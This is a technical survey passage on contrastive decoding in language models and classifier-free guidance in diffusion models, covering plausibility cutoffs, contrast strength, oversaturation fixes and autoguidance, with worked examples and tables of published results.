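The damage is smaller than in 2022 but still large, and some of it may not come from the contrast. Where the two prompts give identical probabilities, subtracting half the log probability leaves the square root of each probability, which flattens the distribution. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, taking square roots and renormalizing reduces the first token's probability to about 3 percent. Bi and colleagues describe sampling the next token from the adjusted distribution, in which case the cutoff also has to undo this flattening.

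### Contrast strength

The original score contains only the ratio. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep the cutoff but score the surviving tokens by

(1 + β)·log p_expert(x) − β·log p_amateur(x)

The formula equals log p_expert(x) plus β times the log ratio, so it tilts the expert's distribution with w = β. At β = 0 the contrast disappears, and as β grows the ranking approaches that of the original method. Where the two models agree, the formula returns the expert's probabilities, which avoids the flattening.

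Several later methods use log p_expert − λ·log p_amateur with λ below 1. When the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, this is equivalent to tilting with w = λ/(1 − λ). *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) uses this form for looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times. It uses the prediction after the last pass as the expert and the prediction after an earlier pass as the amateur.

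| Method | Weight on the amateur | Equivalent w | Cutoff α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, OPT models | 1 | unlimited | 0.1 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bi and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | not given |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0.1 |

The cutoff matters less when the contrast is weak. The natural logarithm of the expert's probability for "Net-Message" is −19.6, and at w = 0.5 the ratio adds 5.3. The total of −14.3 is far below the −2.3 of a token with probability 0.1 under both models. "Net-Message" would overtake that token only at w above about 1.6. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that results are fairly insensitive to α as long as β is below 1.

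The cutoff protects much less against a contrast that is too strong. O'Brien and Lewis kept α at 0.1 and varied β on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama models of different sizes.

| Expert | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
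| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

At β = 1, the largest model does worse than with no contrast, even though every token it generates has passed the probability cutoff. It also has the widest gap to the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. O'Brien and Lewis note that a high β does more harm when this gap is large.

Other sweeps also favor moderate values. Bi and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, equivalent to w = 0.25, 1 and 4, and 0.5 was best for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For models that answer questions about sound, *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) found that gains from a useful amateur level off at a strength of about 1. A badly chosen amateur does harm at any strength, so it makes sense to test the amateur before tuning anything else.

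### Choosing α

Setting α to 0.1 is more a convention than a tested optimum. Li and colleagues used this value throughout and reported that it worked across domains. Yu and colleagues adopted it from them for all their experiments. The effect of α can at least be calculated.

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token is certain to be the only survivor above | 99% | 91% | 67% |
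| Most tokens that can survive if the top one has 50% | 101 | 11 | 3 |
| Most tokens that can survive if the top one has 20% | 401 | 41 | 9 |

The last two rows are upper limits. The cutoff can remove every token except the top one even when the expert's probability is spread over many tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each, a cutoff of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.03 and removes all 70, which have a combined probability of 0.7.

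This can be a serious drawback when many different words would do. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic training text by contrasting an ordinary model with a small one trained on toxic text. They argue that the standard cutoff suppresses too many informative tokens and leads to incoherent rewrites. Their replacement lowers the scores of only the tokens that the toxic model favors most, and leaves all other scores unchanged. It penalizes more tokens when the models disagree more. No token can gain points by being extremely rare under the toxic model, which blocks cases like "Net-Message". The limitation is that the contrast can only discourage tokens, so it cannot single out something that only the better model has learned.

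The effect of a cutoff also depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. Raising the temperature to 2 turns every ratio between two probabilities into its square root, so a cutoff of 0.1 applied afterwards admits the same tokens as a cutoff of 0.01 applied before. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive decoding for models that handle images, applies temperature after the cutoff in open-ended generation. Notation also varies. Many papers on image models write β for the cutoff and α for the contrast strength, so "α = 1" in those papers does not mean greedy decoding.

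The decoder can either search for the highest-scoring text or sample. Li and colleagues' sampling variant draws each token that passes the cutoff with a probability proportional to its ratio. On GPT-2 XL, its MAUVE score was 0.85, against 0.92 for search, and human raters found search more coherent in 54 percent of comparisons and sampling more coherent in 42 percent. Search needs the cutoff because a single junk token with an extreme ratio can get the highest score, while sampling needs it because thousands of junk tokens can together have a large share of the probability.

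### Small departures add up

The floor applies to each token separately, with no additional limit on the probability of the whole text. At α = 0.1, each token can be up to ten times less probable than the top token at its position. A text of 256 tokens, the length that Li and colleagues generated, can therefore be up to 10²⁵⁶ times less probable than the product of the top token probabilities at each position, given the same preceding tokens.

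Good writing is also very improbable, so that number is less alarming than it looks. On Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues found an average log probability of −3.20 per token for human text and −0.79 for the repetitive text that a search for maximum probability produces. Over 256 tokens, the human text is therefore about 10²⁶⁸ times less probable than the repetitive text. A probability limit on the whole text strict enough to exclude the floor's worst case could easily exclude human writing too.

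The more practical concern is that the cutoff depends on what the decoder has already written. In an arithmetic example from Yu and colleagues, ordinary decoding produced 43 × 3 = 129, while contrastive decoding produced 43 × 3 = 1,293. After the digit 1, both the early and the final prediction favored the correct 2, but the early one gave it a slightly higher probability. Subtracting the early prediction therefore penalized the 2 too heavily, and the decoder chose a comma instead. The comma passed the cutoff of 0.1, so it must have been at least a tenth as probable as the 2 in the final prediction. After the comma, more digits were the natural continuation, so the cutoff could not correct the mistake.

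In another example, contrastive decoding changed only the first token, from "The" to "4", and the reasoning that followed went wrong. About 1.2 percent of solutions diverged at the first token. On GSM8K, the method still corrected about 1.5 wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled.

### "Obvious blindness"

The lost 2 in 129 is an example of a more general weakness. Contrastive decoding can miss an answer because the amateur model also gives it a high probability. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls this "obvious blindness".

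Their explanation treats contrastive decoding as a forecast of what a much larger model would predict. Suppose that a token's raw score changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The difference between expert and amateur then gives the slope, and adding a multiple of it to the expert's score extends the line to a larger size. For an amateur temperature T above 1, the score is

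s_expert − s_amateur/T = (1 − 1/T)·[s_expert + (s_expert − s_amateur)/(T − 1)]

so w equals 1/(T − 1). With an expert of 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur of 70 million, T = 3 gives w = 0.5 and imitates a model of about 69 billion parameters. T = 2 gives w = 1 and imitates one of about 680 billion. As T approaches 1, the imaginary model becomes infinitely large. The original method used temperatures of 0.5 and 1, for which the theorem does not hold.

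Real scores do not always follow a straight line as model size increases. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question about which animals can fly but have no backbone, with hints that invertebrates have no backbone and that bees are flying invertebrates. Both models give "Bees" a high probability. The expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly, while the amateur gives this uncommon word very little. Its score therefore rises steeply with model size, and extrapolation ranks it above "Bees".

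With some invented probabilities, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Answer | Expert | Amateur | Tilted score, w = 0.5 | Tilted score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Invertebrates | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The floor at α = 0.1 is 0.06, so both answers pass. An α above 0.17 would remove "Invertebrates", but whenever the top token has a probability of 0.6, it would also remove good tokens with a probability of 0.1, such as "1961". "Invertebrates" and "1961" are both moderately probable under the expert and much less so under the amateur, so no probability floor can separate the right one from the wrong one. Chang and colleagues also say that thresholds alleviate the problem without solving it, and that stricter ones make the output less diverse. Lowering w to 0.5 restores "Bees" in this example without removing any tokens.

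O'Brien and Lewis's results are consistent with this criticism. In their hand-checked sample of 100 math problems, contrastive decoding reduced missing steps and misunderstandings but increased arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 72.2 to 69.9 percent. A small model may also get basic arithmetic and well-known facts right. However, the changes are small and could have other causes.

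Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of intermediate size, whose probabilities show whether a curve is flattening out as model size grows. Training adjusts the amateur so that the usual subtraction gives the value each curve is approaching. This requires extra training but does not slow generation. On CommonsenseQA and LAMBADA, two tests of word prediction, the method gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a lower perplexity than the 12-billion-parameter model of the same family. It needs a family of models trained on similar data, which many users will not have.

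### Does the cutoff do the work?

Contrastive decoding is a popular way to stop image-reading models from describing objects that are not in the picture. The amateur is usually the same model given a damaged input, such as an image with added noise. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the reported improvements have little to do with the contrast.

Yin and colleagues studied POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a cell phone in the image?", half of which have "Yes" as the correct answer. In one case, the model gave "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent, so plain sampling would answer wrongly 8.8 percent of the time. A cutoff of 0.1 sets the threshold at a tenth of the highest probability, or 9.12 percent. This just removes "Yes", so the model always answers correctly. Sampling then gives the same result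 as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Yin and colleagues added the cutoff alone to ordinary sampling and found that it accounted for nearly all the gains attributed to contrastive decoding.

How closely the cutoff α approximates greedy decoding depends on the model's confidence. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the cutoff keeps both until α exceeds about 0.43. At α = 0.1, the cutoff can lower the error rate on a yes-or-no question by at most about 9 percentage points.

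The cutoff cannot explain gains over a greedy baseline, but Yin and colleagues found that such gains can come from a shift toward answering "Yes". The damaged images made the model answer "No" too often, so subtracting those predictions pushed its answers the other way. Visual contrastive decoding, which adds noise to the image, raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on a set of questions where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9 to 78.0 percent where the model already said "Yes" too often. Telling the model to answer "Yes" if possible produced comparable gains.

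Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They sampled with the cutoff but without the contrast, and found that raising the cutoff made the captions more like those from greedy decoding. Greedy decoding accounted for most of the improvement reported for three contrastive methods. When they kept the cutoff but replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the contrast detects invented objects.

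For text, the evidence suggests that the gains don't come from the cutoff alone. O'Brien and Lewis anticipated the objection by testing the cutoff without the contrast (β = 0). It improved single sampled answers, as the critics would predict. When they sampled many solutions and took the majority answer, the cutoff alone brought no benefit, whereas the full method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.0 to 74.0 percent with 20 solutions. The content of the contrast also clearly mattered when Yu and colleagues tested Huginn, the weaker of their two models, on GSM8K. The model scored 33.2 percent with greedy decoding, 33.4 percent with a control that used a noisy copy of the final state as the amateur, and 36.6 percent with their method, which used an earlier pass.

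The criticism also cannot explain the original results on open-ended text, where greedy decoding does very badly. On Wikipedia passages, GPT-2 XL scored 0.05 on MAUVE with greedy decoding and 0.92 with contrastive decoding. A cutoff that merely imitated greedy decoding would therefore have made the text much worse.

The near-greedy explanation therefore applies mainly to tasks with one right answer and to comparisons with plain sampling. Two extra baselines, greedy decoding and sampling with the cutoff alone, are enough to check for it. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a greedy baseline for this reason.

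### Min-p sampling

Used without the contrast, the cutoff is a sampling method called min-p. It keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one and samples from those tokens. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) recommends it for creative writing, where users raise the temperature to get more varied text but also make junk tokens more likely. In the paper's automatic creative writing test, a cutoff of 0.1 at a temperature of 1.5 did best. Human raters also scored min-p above top-p sampling, the common alternative, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set value.

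*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes these benefits. The creators of min-p ran a second human study after the paper criticized the first. According to the critique, the new data again show no advantage in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Min-p does better mainly at high temperatures, where every method scores worse than at ordinary ones, so a user who wants the best text could keep the temperature down instead.

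The disputed advantage appears at high temperatures, where a cutoff should help most. High temperatures move probability into the tail of the distribution, much as a strong contrast does, and the cutoff removes it. At a temperature of 1 and without any contrast, the cutoff has less to correct, and the human ratings give little reason to prefer the cutoff to top-p.

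## Keeping strongly guided diffusion samples close to the data

The α cutoff in contrastive decoding works because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the decoder can delete the implausible ones. A diffusion model has no such list of candidates and computes only a direction in which to change the image at each step. Methods for keeping strongly guided images plausible therefore alter that direction or the resulting image.

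### From a classifier to a density ratio

A diffusion model is trained on real images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to estimate the clean image behind each noisy one. This estimate also yields the score, the gradient of the noisy image's log probability, which points in the direction where that probability rises fastest. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, moves a little toward the estimated clean image, lowers the noise level and repeats, usually for a few dozen steps. Early steps settle the composition, and later ones fill in the details. The DDIM sampler is deterministic given its starting noise, while DDPM adds fresh noise at every step.

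Classifier-free guidance grew out of classifier guidance, which uses a separate classifier to make images fit their label more strongly. Its target is p(x|c)·p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability that image x has label c. Ho and Salimans wanted to do without the classifier, partly because following a classifier's gradient may produce images that merely fool it. Bayes' rule provides a substitute:

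p(c|x) = p(c)·p(x|c)/p(x)

Since p(c) is the same for every image, the target becomes, apart from normalization,

p(x|c)·[p(x|c)/p(x)]^w

This is the labeled distribution tilted by the density ratio. The gradient of its logarithm is

(1 + w)·s(x, c) − w·s(x)

where s(x, c) is the score with the label and s(x) the score without it. Guidance applies this combination at every noise level, with noise predictions in place of scores. To teach the network both predictions, training replaces the label with an empty one for, say, 10 or 20 percent of the images.

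Most later papers count guidance strength from 1 instead of 0, so a published scale of 15 corresponds to w = 14.

### The 1/p(c) limit

The unlabeled distribution is a mixture of all the labeled ones, including the one in the numerator:

p(x) = Σ p(c′)·p(x|c′) ≥ p(c)·p(x|c)

Dividing both sides by p(c)·p(x) shows that the density ratio p(x|c)/p(x) cannot exceed 1/p(c). For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is about 1,000 if the classes are equally common. Adding noise to every image preserves the mixture, so the limit holds at every noise level. Contrastive decoding has no such limit, because the expert's distribution is not a component of the amateur's.

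By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(c|x)/p(c), so it can't exceed 1/p(c), and ordinary images of a class are often close to that limit. If a perfect classifier is 90 percent sure that a typical photo shows a castle, no other image's ratio can be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as high. Even at w = 10, tilting can raise another image's probability relative to the photo's by a factor of at most 2.9. An image that was a million times less probable than the photo would still be more than 300,000 times less probable after tilting.

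The limit offers less protection for text prompts. A detailed caption may have a p(c) of one in a billion, and a typical image that fits it may also fit many other captions. Such an image has a ratio far below the limit, so an unusual image that matches the caption more distinctively can have a higher ratio.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose that each "image" is a single number, that p(x|c) is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and that p(x) has mean 0 and variance 2. Tilting produces another bell curve. One divided by its variance is (1 + w)/1 − w/2, or 1 + w/2, and its mean is

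(1 + w)/(1 + w/2)

The mean rises from 1 toward 2 as w grows, but never passes 2. The bound 1/p(c) does not apply directly here because the labels are continuous, but the ratio still has a maximum of about 2.3, at x = 2. Beyond that it falls, because p(x) is broader than p(x|c) and shrinks more slowly in the tail.

Now suppose the model wrongly gives p(x) a variance of 1. The ratio then has no maximum, as with the two equally wide bell curves earlier, and the tilted mean becomes 1 + w. At w = 9, the samples center on 10, nine standard deviations from the true center of p(x|c).

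| w | Mean, correct variance of 2 | Mean, variance of 1.5 | Mean, variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 14 | 1.88 | 2.65 | 15 |

For a modeled variance v above 1, the mean approaches v/(v − 1) as w grows, which is 11 for a variance of 1.1. With a variance of 0.9, the tilted distribution no longer exists once w reaches 9, because its density stops falling in the tails. Overestimating the variance is much safer, since a variance of 3 keeps the mean below 1.5.

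### Why strong guidance still fails

If the probabilities were exact, strong guidance would favor the most recognizable examples of a class without producing broken images. In practice, high guidance scales cause garish colors, simplified compositions and visible artifacts.

One reason is that training doesn't force the unlabeled prediction to match the mixture of the labeled ones. Ho and Salimans also point out that the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function, so guidance may not follow the gradient of any density ratio. With only a few classes, one could compute the unlabeled score from the labeled ones, which would restore the mixture relation but require one pass through the network for every class.

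The unlabeled predictions are also much less accurate. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Bad images and missing variety both raise it, so lower is better. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, report that a small ImageNet model has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that a misleading classifier can make guided samples arbitrarily bad, and observed similar behavior without a separate classifier.

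Even perfect scores would not make the sampler produce the tilted distribution. A correct sampler would need the score of the tilted distribution after adding noise to it. Guidance adds noise to the two distributions first and tilts afterwards, which gives a different result. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved the Gaussian example exactly for a label that puts the mean of p(x|c) at 0. Moving the mean to 1 leaves the variances unchanged:

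| w | Variance of the tilted distribution | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

With DDIM, the samples at w = 9 are almost identical. Solving the same equation for a mean of 1 shows that they are also slightly displaced. Their average reaches 2.3 at w = 4, where the tilted mean is 1.67, but never rises much above 2.4. In this example, the sampler's error mainly reduces variety, while the error in p(x) moves the samples far from the data.

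In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) derived the exact distribution that deterministic guidance produces. It is the tilted distribution multiplied by the penalty exp(−½·w(1 + w)·S). S is the squared difference between the two scores, summed along the path from noise to image and weighted by how fast the process adds noise at each level. The penalty makes images rarer if their paths cross regions where the labeled and unlabeled predictions disagree strongly.

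Guidance can greatly reduce the variety of samples. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, using a one-dimensional example with exact predictions and a labeled distribution with two peaks. At w = 5, guidance pushed the samples far outside the distribution in the early steps, and one of the peaks almost disappeared from the results.

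Ho and Salimans measured a similar trade-off. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, the FID was 7.3 without guidance, 2.4 at w = 0.3 and 21.5 at w = 4. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images confidently, rose from 82 to 158 to 421. This looks like overoptimization, although FID is an imperfect measure of it. Missing variety raises the FID but may not matter to someone who wants a single good picture.

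Some methods try to sample the tilted distribution correctly. Bradley and Nakkiran alternate ordinary denoising with small random steps that pull the image toward the tilted distribution at the current noise level. They proved that DDPM with guidance w already does this in the limit of small steps, with one correction per step aimed at a tilt of 2w. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) starts from an image made with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise and removes it with guidance. Better sampling can recover variety but cannot correct a wrong density ratio. If the model gives p(x) a variance of 1, even a perfect sampler ends up at 1 + w.

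### Guiding only at some noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance is largely unnecessary at low noise levels and does the most harm at high ones, where it drives all the images for a prompt toward a few templates. Their method sets w to zero above an upper noise limit and below a lower one, and keeps it constant in between. They recommend tuning the upper limit first, with the lower limit at zero, because the lower limit has only a weak effect on the result.

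On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, this improved the FID of the largest model, EDM2-XXL, from 1.81 to 1.40. The best setting guided only 6 of the 32 steps and allowed w to rise from 0.2 to 1.0. In a sweep from w = 0 to w = 3, recall improved most. Recall measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, hardly changed.

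For the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues guided half the steps at w = 15 and chose the limits by eye. Variety and colors improved, but excessive guidance scales could still oversaturate the images. The harm also seems to build up over consecutive steps, because tests that switched guidance on or off at a single step consistently underestimated it.

Jiang and Ma use a smooth schedule. Their guidance strength at each step is proportional to

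w·(1 − ᾱ)·√ᾱ/β

where ᾱ measures how much of the original image remains and β is the rate at which the process adds noise. The factor √ᾱ suppresses guidance when almost no image remains, and 1 − ᾱ suppresses it when almost no noise remains. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, this reduced saturation at high scales and gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than constant guidance.

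A DDIM step estimates the clean image and then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. Ordinary guidance uses the guided prediction for both operations. In *CFG++*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024) use it only to estimate the clean image, and they add back the unlabeled noise prediction. Their scale λ runs from 0 to 1, so the estimate of the clean image lies between the unlabeled and labeled estimates instead of beyond them. They argue that this keeps samples near the surface where realistic images lie.

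However, Chung and colleagues acknowledge that CFG++ is equivalent to ordinary guidance with a particular schedule. In the form that *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* gives, the equivalent strength satisfies

1 + w = λσ/(σ − σ′)

where σ is the current noise level and σ′ the next one. If each step lowers the noise by 10 percent, λ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 4. If each step lowers it by 5 percent, the same λ corresponds to w = 9. A λ below 1 therefore does not limit the optimization pressure, which grows with the number of steps. Chung and colleagues' own matches fit this. They found that λ = 1 was comparable to w = 11.5 with 50 steps, but only to w = 4 with 20 steps and a different sampler.

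CFG++ lowered the FID only slightly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points at each of five matched guidance scales. The FID rose from 13.8 at the weakest scale to 21.2 at the strongest with ordinary guidance, and from 12.8 to 20.9 with CFG++.

### Correcting the colors

Google researchers introduced dynamic thresholding in 2022 with the image generator Imagen. At each step, the method finds a high percentile of the absolute pixel values in the estimated clean image. If this percentile exceeds 1, the normal maximum, the method clips pixel values to that magnitude and divides the image by it. A later method, CFG Rescale, shrinks the guided prediction until its standard deviation is close to that of the labeled prediction. Both methods restrict the range or spread of the values, but neither measures whether the picture is plausible.

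Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, note that thresholding tends to remove detail and does not suit models that work on compressed images, whose values have no fixed range. Their own method, adaptive projected guidance or APG, starts from the difference between the labeled and unlabeled estimates of the clean image and changes it in three ways:

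1. It splits the difference into a part parallel to the labeled estimate and a part at right angles to it, then removes or shrinks the parallel part. Adding a multiple of an image to itself just scales up every pixel value, much like turning up the contrast.
2. It shortens the difference if its length exceeds a limit r.
3. It subtracts a fraction of the differences from earlier steps, so that the same push does not keep accumulating.

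| Model | w | FID, ordinary → APG | Recall, ordinary → APG | Saturation, ordinary → APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 3 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 9 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 14 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

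At the highest scale, APG reduces saturation by about a third but hardly improves FID or recall, so most of the damage to the distribution apparently remains after the colors look normal.

The length limit matters more than the projection for everything except color. When Sadat and colleagues removed one part at a time on EDM2-S, the FID rose from 6.49 to 7.93 without the length limit and to 6.63 without the projection. The limit bounds how steep the log ratio can appear at each step, which makes it the part of APG closest to a plausibility constraint. But APG applies it before multiplying by w, so the largest possible push still grows with the guidance scale. In the faulty Gaussian example, the two estimates differ by at most 1 at every noise level, so a limit of 1 would change nothing and the mean would still be 1 + w.

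Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace oversaturation to an image's low frequencies, its broad areas of color and brightness. When they removed the fine detail from the predictions, the colors stayed oversaturated. When they set the low frequencies to zero where they changed little between steps, the oversaturation largely disappeared. They explain that small pushes in the same direction accumulate there, while larger, fluctuating ones tend to cancel out.

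Their method, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency part of the guidance wherever the low frequencies have changed since the last step by less than the average plus one standard deviation. The factor of one half is based on an estimate that about two thirds of the image falls below this threshold. For a normal distribution the share would be 84 percent, so the factor is better seen as a setting that happened to work.

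Song and Lai compared their method with APG and ordinary guidance at three scales. Each cell gives FID and then saturation.

| Model | w | Ordinary guidance | APG | LF-CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4 | 37.45, 0.32 | 39.40, 0.31 | 38.70, 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 9 | 37.36, 0.35 | 36.17, 0.33 | 34.00, 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14 | 39.85, 0.39 | 37.45, 0.36 | 33.76, 0.32 |
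| Stable Diffusion XL | 4 | 91.35, 0.31 | 92.54, 0.30 | 91.67, 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9 | 96.35, 0.34 | 93.08, 0.32 | 90.94, 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 14 | 112.68, 0.39 | 105.83, 0.36 | 94.20, 0.37 |

At w = 4, ordinary guidance has the best FID on both of these models, so the corrections help them only at higher scales. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the corrections already help at w = 4, where the FID is 37.56 with ordinary guidance, 33.71 with APG and 31.21 with LF-CFG. On Stable Diffusion XL, lowering the scale of ordinary guidance to 4 gives almost the same FID as LF-CFG at its best setting. The FIDs for this model are more than three times those that Sadat and colleagues report, so FIDs are comparable only within one paper.

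Zhao and Schwing correct the finished samples instead. They match each generated sample with its nearest neighbor in the real data and train a second model to move samples along the paths from one to the other. This ties the output to the data more directly than any change to the guidance, but it needs real examples and an extra round of training. It may also pull samples toward copies of the training data.

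### A weaker model as the denominator

Karras and colleagues explain that guidance improves image quality as well as the fit to the label because the unlabeled model has a harder task and fits the data more loosely. Its distribution is more spread out, so away from realistic images the numerator falls faster than the denominator, and the gradient of the ratio points back toward the data. A denominator that is too spread out is the safe kind of error in the Gaussian example, where overestimating the variance keeps the mean closer to 1.

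Their method, autoguidance, keeps this effect but drops the contrast between labels. The denominator is a smaller, less trained version of the same model, conditioned on the same label. In the Gaussian example, both curves now have a mean of 1, but the denominator has a variance of 2. As w grows, the tilted mean stays at 1 and only the variance shrinks.

On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, autoguidance had a better FID than both ordinary guidance and the limited interval. The table gives the best w for each method in brackets.

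| Model | No guidance | Ordinary guidance | Limited interval | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.56 | 2.23 (0.4) | 1.68 (1.1) | 1.34 (1.1) |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.91 | 1.81 (0.2) | 1.40 (1.0) | 1.25 (1.05) |

Autoguidance also improved the FID of EDM2-S without labels, from 11.67 to 3.86. Training the weaker model for EDM2-S added only 3.6 percent to the training compute. However, all these results come from fairly weak guidance. Karras and colleagues' examples with a text-to-image model go up to w = 3, far below the highest scale tested with APG and LF-CFG.

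The weaker model has to make the same kinds of errors as the main one, only larger. Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good model. When the main model had 5 percent dropout (random switching-off of parts of the network) and the weaker one had 10 percent, guidance brought the FID from 4.98 back to 2.55. When one model had dropout and the other had extra input noise, guidance did not help. If the "weaker" model were narrower than the main one in some region, the ratio there would increase with distance from the data, and stronger guidance would push samples farther away.

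Large image generators often have no suitable weaker version. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making one on the fly by running the main model a second time with dropout switched on. This may not work, since Karras and colleagues tried deriving the weaker model from an undamaged main model in similar artificial ways, without success.

### Repairing symptoms or changing the ratio

| Fix | What it changes | Density ratio | Highest w in these tests |
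|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding, CFG Rescale | range or spread of pixel values | same | 14 (CFG Rescale) |
| APG | contrast, and length of each push | same, but with a bounded slope | 14 |
| LF-CFG | guidance on slowly changing areas of color | same | 14 |
| Limited interval | noise levels with guidance | same | 15 |
| CFG++ | strength at each noise level | same | 11.5 |
| Autoguidance | model in the denominator | replaced | 3 |

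Thresholding, rescaling, LF-CFG and APG's projection correct visible symptoms. The limited interval and CFG++ change how strongly the ratio acts at each step but leave the ratio and its errors unchanged. If guidance in the faulty Gaussian example acts only between noise levels of 0.19 and 1.61, the best interval for EDM2-XXL, the mean is about 1 + 0.45w, which grows less than half as fast as before but still without limit.

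Only autoguidance replaces the ratio, and its safety depends on the weaker model being more spread out everywhere the sampler goes. None of these methods sets a lower bound on p(x|c) or an upper bound on the ratio, so none guarantees that samples will stay close to the data if a user raises w beyond the tested range.

### Guidance in language models

For text, guidance scores each possible next token by

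(1 + w)·log p(token given prompt) − w·log p(token without prompt)

This matches O'Brien and Lewis's formula for contrastive decoding, with the prompted model as expert and the unprompted one as amateur. A language model can compute this score for its whole vocabulary, so the decoder can sample the tilted next-token distribution exactly. The resulting distribution over complete texts still differs from the one obtained by tilting complete texts directly, because the decoder renormalizes after every token.

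The 1/p(c) limit is almost useless here. A 20-token prompt in which each token has probability 0.1 has a p(c) of 10⁻²⁰, so even exact probabilities would allow a ratio of 10²⁰. A probability floor is much more effective, and it is easy to add because the token probabilities are available. Bi and colleagues' ablation showed how much damage removing the floor does when the contrast is between two prompts.

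Yu and colleagues also keep the plausibility floor. They compare their method for looped models, in which an early pass through the layers serves as the weaker version of the final one, to autoguidance. On GSM8K, Huginn scored 36.4 percent with the eighth of its 32 passes as the amateur, but 32.9 percent with the twentieth, slightly less than with greedy decoding. The twentieth pass may be too similar to the last for a useful contrast.

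Guidance can also be limited to certain tokens, just as it can be limited to an interval of noise levels. A 2026 method called MTI applies guidance with a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid, only where the model is uncertain about the next token. When Yu and colleagues tested MTI on GSM8K, it scored 33.5 percent with the Huginn model, barely above greedy decoding. With Ouro, a stronger model, it scored 76.9 percent, below both greedy decoding (78.7) and their own method (81.1).

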